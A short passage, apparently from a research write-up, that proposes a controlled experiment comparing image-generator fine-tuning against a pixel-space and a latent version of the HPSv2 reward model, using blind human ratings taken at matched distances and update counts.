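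A fair test would train the same generator twice, once with each of two reward models that rank images the same way and differ mainly in their input. HPSv2 and its stitched version from StitchVM come close to this. Both runs would need to use the same algorithm and anchor, and continue well past the point where the reward stops tracking quality. People who didn't know which reward was used would rate samples at regular intervals. The ratings should be compared at equal distances from the original model as well as after equal numbers of updates, because a latent reward might simply move the generator faster. Repeating the test with a group-relative method, which doesn't use the reward's gradient, would show how much of any difference comes from the short gradient path.
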